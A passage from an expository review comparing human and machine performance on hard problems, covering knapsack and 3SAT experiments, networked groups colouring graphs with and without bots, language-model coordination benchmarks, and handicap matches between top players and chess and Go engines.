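Participants solved 50.3% of the knapsacks across all sessions. Each one-unit increase in Sahni-k reduced the odds of success by about 43%. The participants did better than the 20 people in the earlier experiment, perhaps partly because of practice. They apparently saw each knapsack eight times, though nobody told them whether their answers were right.

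The drugs made people work longer without making them more successful. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 more seconds and made about six more moves per attempt. But the average gain per move fell with all three drugs, and the sets of items they ended up with were worth slightly less than with the placebo. The first full knapsack they tried also had fewer items in common with the best one, so people seem to have searched less systematically.

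Extra time may still help people who have taken no drugs. In Murawski and Bossaerts' experiment, longer attempts were associated with higher knapsack values, but not with a higher chance of finding the optimum.

Financial incentives for better solutions also had no measurable benefit in a much larger experiment. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) asked 1,408 people to solve ten knapsack problems each with suggestions from a machine-learning model. Some participants submitted solutions worth less than the model's suggestion, although the two were easy to compare. Low pay is a plausible reason for the errors in the WeChat game, but it probably explains less of the shortfall on knapsack problems. However, the suggestions may have changed how hard people tried, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test whether money improves unaided performance.

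### Deliberation in monkeys

Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, taught two rhesus macaques a simple knapsack task. The monkeys first learned that each of 11 pictures stood for a specific amount of juice, from 0.1 to 0.7 ml. They then saw five of the pictures at a time and had five seconds to touch the ones they wanted. They received the total if it was at most 0.8 ml; otherwise they got nothing and had to wait. The monkeys did better than random selection on nearly all of the 462 possible sets of five pictures.

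In this task an item's weight is the same as its value, so the greedy rule always selects the largest amount that fits. If the limit is 0.8 ml and the screen offers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 ml, the rule selects 0.6 and then nothing else fits, while 0.5 and 0.3 add up to exactly 0.8. A monkey has to consider those two amounts together to find this solution, and it cannot undo a choice.

Hong and Stauffer compared the monkeys' choices with those of the greedy rule and of several algorithms that search through combinations. More than 40% of the choices matched one of the algorithms exactly, compared with less than 2.5% for random selections. When their choices resembled a search through combinations, the monkeys had waited longer before the first touch and made the remaining choices faster. This held even when the same five amounts were on offer, so harder knapsacks alone do not explain the difference.

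The timing is good evidence that the monkeys sometimes planned a combination before acting. It is weaker evidence that they followed any particular algorithm, since different procedures can produce the same choice among five items. The monkeys were more likely to search through combinations when the knapsacks were more complex, but their results still got worse. With only two animals, it is hard to say how general these findings are.

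### Constrainedness

Sahni-k depends on one particular algorithm, and a knapsack with a high k can be easier for other programs than one with a low k. In Bowman and colleagues' study, a general-purpose solver needed almost four times as much work for the knapsack with k = 0 as for one with k = 3. Researchers have therefore looked for measures of difficulty that do not depend on a solving method.

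Most of this work uses yes-or-no versions of the problems. For a knapsack, the question is whether any set of items within the weight limit reaches a target value. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four items of weights 2, 5, 8 and 4 and values 3, 2, 6 and 9. With a weight limit of 10 and a target of 15, the answer is no, because the best value within the limit is 12. With a limit of 12 and a target of 12, the answer is yes, and three sets qualify.

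Constrainedness is how tightly the requirements restrict the solutions. A low weight limit or a high target value makes a knapsack problem more constrained. When Yadav and colleagues generated random knapsack problems with 50 items and gradually tightened the requirements, the share with a solution dropped abruptly from nearly all to nearly none. Two solvers that work in different ways both took longest near this drop. Problems with loose requirements are easy because many sets of items meet them, and those with very tight requirements are easy because a solver can quickly show that no set does. In between, the solver may have to search for a long time before it finds a solution or rules one out.

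The same jump occurs in 3SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For example, a clause might require that x₁ is false, x₂ is true or x₃ is false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

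A clause with three different variables rules out one eighth of all assignments, because each of its conditions fails half of the time. A random formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has on average

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

satisfying assignments. With five variables, that is 8.4 for 10 clauses, 1.3 for 24 and 0.3 for 35. Formulas with 10 clauses nearly always have a solution, those with 24 have one about half of the time, and those with 35 rarely do. For formulas with very many variables, the jump becomes much sharper and occurs at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

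Constrainedness describes what is typical of random instances, but a particular instance may be easier or harder. Instance complexity measures how close the answer is to changing. For a knapsack it is

|target value − best possible value| / total value of all items.

Instance complexity is 3/20, or 0.15, in both of Yadav and colleagues' examples. If the target in the first example were 13 instead of 15, the answer would still be no, but instance complexity would fall to 0.05. The name is misleading because a lower instance complexity means a harder instance.

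### Tours, formulas and knapsacks compared

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) tested whether these measures predict difficulty for people. One group decided whether maps had a tour within a given length. Another worked on 3SAT formulas, shown as light bulbs with three switches each. The researchers compared both groups' results with those of an earlier knapsack experiment. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the last column uses that as the baseline.

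| Problem | Size | Possible solutions | Time limit | Accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 20 cities | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 40 s | 85% | 70% |
| 3SAT | 5 variables | 32 | 110 s | 87% | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 64 | 25 s | 83% | 66% |

The accuracies are similar partly by design. The researchers used pilot tests to choose sizes and time limits that would make the tours and formulas neither too easy nor too hard, and for 3SAT they aimed for about 85% accuracy. To make the tasks about equally difficult, they gave people maps with 20 cities but formulas with only five variables, and allowed almost three times as long for the formulas. These differences suggest that a picture helps a great deal, but the comparison is imprecise because the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to difficulty and the formulas also had to fit on the screen.

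Near the jump, the odds of a correct answer were about an eighth of the odds elsewhere for tours, a fifth for 3SAT and a quarter for knapsacks. For tours, this corresponds to roughly 75% accuracy near the jump and 96% away from it.

The human gap on maps of this size helps explain the result for tours. In a square with sides of length 1, the shortest tour through 20 random cities averages 3.83. The loose limit in the experiment was 4.43, so a tour that was 10% too long would usually still meet it. Near the jump the limit was 3.80, so people often had to find a tour very close to the shortest one to see that the answer was yes. People with the same skill can therefore score very differently depending on where the experimenter sets the limit.

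Instance complexity explained 74% of the differences in accuracy between maps and 47% of those between knapsacks, but only 17% of those between 3SAT formulas. It could hardly explain more for 3SAT, because every formula with a solution has an instance complexity of zero. People spent more time on maps and formulas near the jump than on those far below it, so they noticed at least some of the difficulty, but the extra time did not make up for it.

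In theory, "no" is harder to justify than "yes", because it requires ruling out every set. Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) found no difference in accuracy between the two cases when 20 people each judged 56 knapsacks in a brain scanner, as reported in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*. Participants were right 78% of the time, with individual scores from 48% to 95%. On 3SAT, people in the 2022 experiment did worse when the correct answer was "yes". They may have answered "no" when they failed to find a solution, which would be correct whenever none existed.

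### What solvers can handle

A computer can check every possibility in these instances in far less than a thousandth of a second, because a five-variable formula has only 32 assignments and six items form only 64 sets. Yadav and colleagues used general-purpose solvers on knapsacks with 50 items, which have about 10¹⁵ possible sets.

A computer can solve much larger knapsack problems if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. Dynamic programming, which builds the solution from the answers to smaller problems, fills in a table with the best value for every weight limit, first with one item available, then with two, and so on. The ten-item example above needs 10 × 265 = 2,650 entries. A knapsack with 1,000 items and a limit of 100,000 needs 100 million, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. This doesn't contradict NP-hardness, because the table grows tenfold with every digit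 added to the weights.

For satisfiability, the best solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from practical tasks such as checking computer chips. But random 3SAT formulas near the jump can be too hard for exact solvers even when they have fewer than a thousand variables. Machines are therefore far ahead of unaided people on both problems, but how large an instance they can solve depends heavily on its structure.

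Some of the machines' advantage comes from memory rather than better ideas. Murawski and Bossaerts point out that dynamic programming needs much more working memory than people have, and they suggest giving people a table like the one it fills in. A patient person with a spreadsheet could fill in all 2,650 entries and be certain of finding the best set of items.

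## Groups of people colouring networks and reaching consensus

The people who drew tours and packed knapsacks worked alone and could see the whole problem, but many practical problems are split between people who each see only a part. When university departments share lecture rooms, for example, each has to avoid bookings that clash with another's, and perhaps no one sees the full timetable.

Graph colouring is a mathematical version of this problem. A graph, or network, is a set of nodes with links between some of them. A valid colouring gives every node a different colour from its neighbours, the nodes linked to it. In the timetable, the nodes are events, the links join events that overlap in time, and the colours are rooms. With three or more colours, deciding whether a valid colouring exists is NP-hard, and even colouring a network with many more colours than necessary is hard in general.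 Deciding is easy with two colours, because a program can colour one node red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red and so on, until every node has a colour or two neighbours share one.

In the consensus problem, every node must end up the same colour. This is trivial for anyone who sees and controls the whole network, since they can make every node red. It is difficult only for a group whose members cannot talk to each other. Comparing consensus with colouring therefore helps to separate the difficulty of finding a solution from the difficulty of agreeing on one.

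### Thirty-eight students with one node each

*An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) reports 38 trials with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In each trial, 38 students sat at separate workstations and each controlled the colour of one node, which they could change at any time. They were given the minimum number of colours the network needed and had five minutes to find a valid colouring. In one session, everyone earned $5 if the group succeeded. In the other, each student earned $5 if their own node differed in colour from all its neighbours at the end. The two payment schemes led to similar results.

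Four of the networks were based on a ring: a plain ring, rings with 5 or 20 extra links across them, and a ring with two highly connected "leaders". The other two grew by preferential attachment, in which nodes join one at a time and tend to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces hubs, and the largest hub had 13 links in one network and 22 in the other.

The table gives the average distance between two nodes, in links, and the average time, with unsolved trials counted as 300 seconds. The last column is for a simple program that repeatedly picks a random node with a clash and gives it a colour that none of its neighbours has, or a random colour if no such colour is available.

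| Network | Colours | Average distance | Trials solved | Average time | Colour changes by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ring | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 378 |
| Ring, 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 687 |
| Ring, 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 8,265 |
| Ring with leaders | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per new node | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 1,744 |
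| Preferential attachment, 3 links per new node | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 4,703 |

Groups solved 31 of the 38 trials, half of them within 44 seconds. Extra links across the ring gave some students more neighbours to differ from with the same two colours, but the groups finished sooner. Kearns and colleagues suggest that shorter distances between students helped because clashes had fewer links to travel before the group resolved them.

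The same extra links greatly hindered the program. If 38 simulated agents each made a change every 1.5 seconds, 8,797 changes would take almost six minutes, while the students needed 41 seconds on average. The students had more information than the program in some trials, but the comparison suggests that people coordinate better than a crude local rule on some networks.

### Why more information sometimes hurt

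In some trials the students saw only the colours of their neighbours. In others they also saw how many links each neighbour had, or the colours of the whole network. Groups solved the rings faster when they had more information. A two-colour ring has only two valid colourings, and students who saw the whole ring quickly settled on one. Groups who saw only their neighbours' colours often swung back and forth between the two.

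On the preferential-attachment networks, showing students more of the network made groups slower. Groups failed all four trials in which students saw the whole network. The reported totals imply that they solved all four trials with the narrowest view and two of the four with the intermediate one. The low success rate on these networks therefore came entirely from the trials with extra information, though chance may have played a part because there were only four trials for each view.

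Kearns and colleagues suggest that the wider view overloaded the students or distracted them from their own nodes. These networks also have no obvious pattern that everyone can aim for, and a hub that changes colour can create conflicts with many neighbours at once.

In the exit survey, many students said they tried to avoid clashes with highly connected neighbours. *The Dynamics of Two Cognitive Heuristics for Coordination on Networks* (Rahwan, Jahedpari and Abdallah, 2010) simulated this strategy and found that it usually helped on preferential-attachment networks. In the worst runs, though, giving more weight to neighbours' connections could make the problem harder. This might explain some of the failures with the intermediate view, but the simulation did not cover agents who see the whole network.

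None of the six networks is difficult for a program with access to the whole network. The ring networks need only two colours. In the preferential-attachment networks, each new node links to two or three earlier ones. If a program colours the nodes in the order they joined, each has at most two or three neighbours that are already coloured, so one of the three or four available colours, respectively, is always free. Without this order, a program can find a suitable one by repeatedly removing the node with the fewest remaining links, then colouring the nodes in reverse order of removal. Either way, it takes far less than a second and never has to undo a choice. The students struggled because they had to coordinate, not because graph colouring is NP-hard in general.

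### The same networks with opposite goals

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave 36 students both tasks on the same 18 networks. The basic network was a chain of six cliques, each a group of six nodes all linked to each other, with a single link between one clique and the next. The researchers replaced a varying share of the links within cliques with links to random nodes. Students saw only their neighbours, and each earned $2 if the group succeeded within three minutes.

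Groups solved all 18 colouring trials and 17 of the 18 consensus trials. Replacing more links made consensus significantly faster and colouring significantly slower. On the networks with intact or nearly intact cliques, consensus took longer than colouring even though colouring is the computationally harder problem, so computational complexity did not determine the difficulty for these groups.

Counting the solutions helps to explain this. In the original chain, a clique needs six different colours, which its members can arrange in 720 ways. Each later clique then has 600 arrangements that avoid a clash across its link to the previous one. The chain therefore has 720 × 600⁵, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, valid colourings, and each clique can find its part almost independently. Consensus has only nine solutions, one for each available colour, and all six cliques have to choose the same one. In the consensus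 trials, cliques agreed internally quite quickly, then spent most of the time trying to settle on one of the two or three remaining colours. Long-distance links help cliques to settle on one colour, but in colouring they make the choices of distant people depend on each other.

Part of the slowdown in colouring could come from having fewer colours rather than from the long-distance links. Judd and colleagues always provided the minimum number of colours needed to colour the network, which is six while any clique is intact but probably three or four once all the links are random. Simulated agents that chose the colour with the fewest conflicts showed the same reversal between the two tasks, so the reversal does not depend on anything peculiar to human thinking.

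### One person in control of the whole network

Dworkin and Kearns (2015), in *From "In" to "Over"*, removed the need to coordinate. About 100 students each worked alone and controlled every node in 30 networks, each with 20 nodes and 40 links. The exercise counted towards their course grade, and faster solutions scored better.

The students took 183 seconds per network on average, and the fastest averaged 75. Preferential-attachment networks, on which the groups had failed most often, were now the easiest, at 164 seconds. Someone who controls the whole network can colour the hubs first and fit the other nodes around them, and many students did something like this. One student dragged the nodes into columns with no links inside any column, then gave each column its own colour.

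*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) offers a rough comparison from a later experiment. Groups of people recruited online had five minutes to colour preferential-attachment networks of 20 nodes with three colours, and each person saw only their neighbours. Without outside help, 20 of the 30 groups succeeded. If the failures count as 300 seconds, the average time was 207 seconds, which is a lower limit because the groups that failed would have needed longer.

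Twenty people with one node each took at least a quarter longer than a single person with all 20. Their combined working time was over an hour, compared with less than three minutes for the single person. The students had a grade at stake and practised on many networks, so coordination explains only part of the difference. But the difference is large enough to suggest that dividing the problem greatly increased the working time needed to solve it.

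### How random moves free a stuck group

A group can get stuck even if all its members make sensible choices. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) illustrates this with a network of six nodes and two colours. Nodes A and B are linked to each other. A is also linked to C and D, and B to E and F.

Suppose A and B are red and the other four are blue, so the only clash is between A and B. If B turns blue, it stops clashing with A but starts clashing with E and F. Likewise, if A turns blue, it clashes with C and D. The outer nodes have no clashes, so changing one of them can only add some. Every single change therefore increases the number of clashes, although a valid colouring exists.

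Now suppose B turns blue at random. The number of clashes rises from one to two, but E and F can each remove a clash by turning red. Once one of them does, B is better off staying blue, and the other soon turns red too. The result is a valid colouring, with A, E and F red and B, C and D blue. If B gets another turn before either E or F moves, it goes back to red and the group is stuck again. With turns in random order, E or F moves before B two times out of three, so that is how often a random change by B frees the group.

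Jones and colleagues worked through all possible starting colours and orders of moves for this network. Agents that always minimised their own clashes got stuck in 29 of 120 cases (24%). People seem to know about this problem. In the 2006 experiment, students created a clash 181 times when they could have chosen a colour without one, and many said they did so to shake up a group that had stopped making progress.

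### Bots that sometimes act at random

Shirado and Christakis tested whether adding such moves would help. In 180 sessions they replaced three of the 20 people with bots, simple programs that acted every 1.5 seconds. A bot normally chose the colour least common among its neighbours, but in some sessions it chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The table shows how many of the 20 groups in each condition succeeded and the median time, counting failures as 300 seconds. The paper's supplementary information gives the results for all conditions.

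| Random choices | Bots at the best-connected nodes | Bots at the least-connected nodes | Bots at random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 groups, 171 s | 10 groups, 267 s | 9 groups, 300 s |
| 10% | 17 groups, 103 s | 13 groups, 159 s | 11 groups, 269 s |
| 30% | 10 groups, 298 s | 14 groups, 71 s | 10 groups, 297 s |

Groups without bots took a median of 232 seconds. Well-connected bots that chose at random 10% of the time reduced this by 56%, and 85% of the groups with these bots succeeded, compared with 67% of those without bots. These bots also shortened unresolvable clashes between people who had no direct link to a bot. Well-connected bots that never acted at random reduced the number of clashes, but the unresolvable ones lasted longer.

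The evidence for the best kind of bot is good but not overwhelming. Of the nine kinds, only this one produced a significant difference from the groups without bots. A difference that large would occur by chance 1.5% of the time, but this is weaker evidence when it comes from the best of nine comparisons. Adjusting for the number of valid colourings of each network reduced the probability to 0.5%. The median was even lower with bots at the least-connected nodes that chose at random 30% of the time, but fewer of those groups succeeded, and their difference from groups without bots could easily be due to chance.

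In another condition, the researchers fixed the colours of three well-connected nodes to match a known solution. Eighteen of 20 groups then succeeded. This success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of groups with the best bots, even though the three bots in each of those groups saw only their neighbours.

Jones and colleagues simulated networks of 50 and 500 agents, without any people, and found that the best amount of randomness varied. When agents had about 20 neighbours each, purely random moves mostly hindered them. A more selective rule succeeded on almost all the networks if nearly every agent used it. Under this rule, an agent acted at random only if it had a clash it could not resolve and none of its neighbours had just changed colour. All these networks needed only two colours, so a program with access to the whole network could have solved them without random moves.

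### How much of the shortfall is coordination

The gap between these groups and a computer has two parts. One is the time people take to search for a colouring, even when a single person controls every node. A network of 20 nodes has about 3.5 billion possible colourings with three colours. A program that colours one node at a time and backs up when it gets stuck normally checks only a tiny fraction of them and finishes in well under a second. The students who worked alone took about three minutes, though they spent some of that time clicking. The other part is coordination, which accounts for the extra time and most of the extra labour when 20 people share the job.

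This makes the group experiments a poor guide to how close human thinking is to any limit. If the students had been able to talk, they could have let one person choose all the colours. An AI system that sees the whole network would easily beat the groups, but so would a fairly simple program, and much of the AI's advantage would come from having more information. Comparing intelligence would require giving machines and people the same restricted view.

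Over about six years, Kearns's laboratory also tested groups on trading, bargaining and voting. Across these experiments and the colouring ones, groups earned 88% of the maximum possible. That figure excludes a later experiment in which groups had to build their own network before voting. Those groups agreed in only 41% of trials.

In the bargaining experiments, linked pairs could share $2 if they agreed how to split it, but each person could often make only a limited number of deals. People earned about 92% of the maximum, and so did a program that closed deals at random until no more were possible. When the researchers added the deals still possible at the end, the human figure rose to about 97%. More than half of the shortfall therefore came from failing to agree on a split, and the rest came from choosing the wrong partners.

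### Groups of language models

Researchers have begun to give similar tasks to groups of language models. In *AgentsNet* (2025), each model controls one node and exchanges messages with its neighbours. The tasks include consensus and colouring, but the colouring task allows one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any node has. A model can therefore always find a free colour for its node, so groups cannot get stuck as in the six-node example. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) runs the AgentsNet tasks with the agents arranged in sequence, in a hierarchy or around a centre, which lets researchers study coordination separately from the model's ability.

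*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) includes colouring with three colours, which is closer to the human task, and varies how much guidance the agents get from conventional algorithms. But the agents in these benchmarks can message each other, while the people in the network experiments could only see each other's colours, so the scores are not directly comparable.

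Language models can also find it difficult to communicate through actions alone. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had to reach a target number together. Most groups running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, failed because they guessed too high, overcorrected and then guessed too low. The students on the ring networks had a similar problem when they saw only their neighbours, but they nearly always settled on one of the two colourings eventually.

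## Chess and Go: how far engines are above the best players

For tours, knapsacks and small networks, a computer can find the best possible solution, so researchers can measure how far people fall short of it. Nobody knows the best possible play in chess or Go, but players can be compared by how often they beat each other. By that measure, the programs that play these games, called engines, are far above every human.

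Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Since a chessboard always has 64 squares and a standard Go board always has 361 points, theorists study versions of the games on boards of any size. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that no polynomial-time method can decide who wins from every position in this version of chess, and in 1983 Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules. Both versions are also NP-hard, and neither proof depends on an unproven conjecture.

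Solving chess or Go exactly is infeasible even on standard-size boards. People and engines both look some moves ahead and then judge the resulting positions without playing them out. Both are using heuristic search, so if relying on heuristics kept machines close to human performance, the gap between engines and the best players should be small.

### The Elo formula and its separate scales

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. It rises when a player does better than the rating predicts and falls when they do worse. Against an opponent whose rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is

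E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 24%. For a gap of 700 points, D/400 is 1.75 and 10 to the power 1.75 is 56.2, so the expected score is 1/57.2, or about 1.7%. In 100 games the weaker player would collect fewer than two points, perhaps from three draws and no wins.

Magnus Carlsen still led the world chess rankings in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Кошмарный слон*. His highest rating was 2,882, in 2014. Engine testers keep their own lists, on which the open-source engine Stockfish was rated a little above 3,600 in 2025, more than 700 points higher than Carlsen's peak. In Go, the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, was rated about 3,850 on the website Go Ratings, while the best networks of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, were rated about 14,000 on KataGo's training site.

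The Go figures show why such subtractions are unreliable. A difference between ratings is meaningful only among players connected by game results. If the testers added 1,000 points to every engine's rating, no prediction about games between engines would change. KataGo's rating is so high because its scale assigns zero to a network that plays at random. Engines on these lists play almost only other engines, often from openings the testers choose, so few results connect their scale to the human one.

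Even a single set of games can give an engine very different ratings, depending on which rating system is used for its opponents. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) calculates one engine's performance rating against titled players. It was about 2,614 based on the players' slow-chess ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, 2,860 based on their blitz ratings on the website Lichess, and 3,036 based on their blitz ratings on Chess.com.

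More games on even terms would not help much to measure the gap either, because a human who lost all 30 games might be 700 rating points weaker than the engine or 1,200.

### Grandmasters with an extra piece

A handicap avoids this problem because it can make the contest close again. In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without one of its pieces. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero runs versions of its engine, Leela, that specialise in playing at odds. The table shows some of their results. "3 min + 2 s" means that a player has three minutes for the game and gains two seconds with every move.

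| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Score, human–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

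Navara, Lenderman, Liang and Xiong hold the title of grandmaster, the highest in chess. Before Leela, no engine had beaten a grandmaster in an official knight-odds match at Lenderman's time control, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The engine Komodo Dragon had won only three of its 21 games in such matches. Lenderman's games were unofficial, so he may have had less reason to try hard.

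Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won comfortably and Liang lost heavily. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference to a new network trained specifically for odds games. If so, handicaps measure both the quality of an engine's moves and how well it creates difficulties for a fallible opponent. The grandmaster Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if this means giving up more material.

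Liang did much better with more time. He scored no wins, four draws and six losses in his ten fastest games, but one win and three draws in the other four. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473, played eight knight-odds games against Leela, with an hour each plus 30 seconds a move. He led 4–3 with one game left, according to a post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), so he finished with at least half the points. Leela examined only 20,000 positions per move and replied almost instantly.

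At fast time controls, even the best players lose to engines when given much larger advantages. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. In blitz games that Leela started without one of its rooks, it won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

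The 2025 tournament in Jerusalem tested rook odds in slow chess. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on one graphics processor, in up to 12 games at once. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Solving the Elo formula for D gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.71/0.29) ≈ 155,

so Leela performed 155 points above its opponents' average of 2,166, at about 2,321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares this with 2,909 in the blitz games against top-50 grandmasters. An extra rook is therefore worth far more to a person who has time to think. Many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers or young adults who may have been stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's performance look worse than it was.

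From these games, the project's Larry Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2,400 would be level with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. By that estimate, the very best players would be favored at knight odds in slow chess, but in blitz Leela is favored against them even at rook odds.

The games from Jerusalem also show that a player can have a high average accuracy and still lose. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by how much their moves reduced their winning chances, according to Stockfish. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90 to 92% despite starting a rook ahead.

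Xiong's result also calls for caution. Leela started without its queen, and Xiong started without a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games, and players could keep trying. Xiong had a losing score on his first day. Nobody else managed an even score at his time control, and the next best result was 25–32.

### How many stones the best Go player needs

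In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before White's first move. White also gives up nearly all the komi, the points White normally receives for moving second. Two stones are worth about 18 points at the start, or 5% of the 361 points on the board.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo with this handicap (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). He resigned the first on 17 July after 245 moves, then won by 4.5 points on 19 July after 290 moves and by 11.5 points on 21 July after 221 moves.

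The conditions favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, believes that the organisers had also switched off KataGo's mode for handicap games, which favours moves that a weaker opponent would find hard to answer.

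Before the match, some analysts suggested that humans might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two because he thought three would give him the advantage. But he had never beaten a similarly strong engine with two stones in practice, and after the match he said he still was not confident he could do so consistently.

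Three games are weak evidence of whether two stones is a fair handicap. Morse estimates that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who have a minute per move. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would be 2.8%. If he had a 30% chance in each, it would be 22%. His victory is therefore good evidence that he does better than 10% under these conditions, but not that two stones make him KataGo's equal.

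Lower-ranked professionals seem to need more handicap stones. On 14 April 2026, an engine called GreenSpot played seven handicap games in Seoul against players ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world. The time control was five minutes plus three 30-second periods, according to Code Name: BlueSpot Operations' *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026). The humans lost on time in their only game with three stones and won their only game with four. They won one of three games with five stones and both games with six, according to a tally in the forum discussion *Code Name* (2026).

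A contributor to another forum discussion, *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, thought the professionals made surprisingly basic mistakes in two of the five-stone games. They were playing fast, so we can't infer from the results how many stones Shin would need with five hours.

### How small losses become near-certain defeat

In his last game against KataGo, Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5. He lost a net seven points over roughly 110 moves of his own, or 0.06 points per move. In the second game he lost about 14 points over 145 moves, or 0.1 per move. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of these points deliberately to simplify the position. But if he had lost as many points without a handicap, he would have lost both games.

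According to Morse, people usually lose to engines by slowly accumulating slips too small to call mistakes. Suppose a player loses an average of d points per move, with a standard deviation of s. After n moves the average total loss is n × d, but its standard deviation is only s × √n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The average loss therefore grows faster than the luck that could offset it. The table uses invented values of 0.1 for d and 0.5 for s.

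| Player's moves | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of winning from an even start | Chance with an 18-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 10 points | 5 points | 2.3% | 95% |
| 150 | 15 points | 6.1 points | 0.7% | 69% |

Over 100 moves, this player almost always loses an even game and almost always wins with two stones. A difference of a tenth of a point per move is enough to decide who wins. By contrast, a slightly longer tour is only slightly worse, because tours are scored by length and not as a win or a loss.

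The calculation treats every move as independent, but moves in real games are not, and losing one fight can set a player back more than dozens of small mistakes. In Shin's first game, KataGo's unusual second move disrupted his month of preparation, although Shin thought the move was a one-point mistake. He later misjudged a fight and lost five stones in the lower right corner.

### What a doubling of search adds

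In 2013 Kai Laskos measured what extra search is worth by having the chess engine Houdini 3 play against itself, with one side allowed to examine twice as many positions per move. The last column gives the Elo gain when draws are ignored.

| Positions per move | Wins for the deeper search | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 | 416 |
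| 32,000 against 16,000 | 63% | 27% | 9% | 208 | 329 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 136 | 268 |
| 4 million against 2 million | 31% | 61% | 9% | 80 | 223 |

The gain per doubling falls by almost three quarters over this range, but the last ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in search, together added about 1,600 Elo points. More computation therefore makes engines much stronger, even though it barely extends the reach of exact search. The total probably overstates the gain against other opponents, because a deeper search is particularly good at finding what a shallower search by the same engine misses.

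Part of the decline comes from draws, which rise from 16% to 61% of games and pull the score towards 50%. In decisive games, the deeper search won 11 times as many as it lost at the top of the table and 3.6 times as many at the bottom. Calculated from those games alone, the Elo gain falls by a little under half. So the benefit of extra search does shrink, but the ordinary Elo figures exaggerate how much.

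Better methods can replace a lot of computation. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an early version of KataGo that matched the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go engine, with about a fiftieth of the training computation. That saving is equivalent to between five and six doublings of computation.

### How far engines are from perfect play

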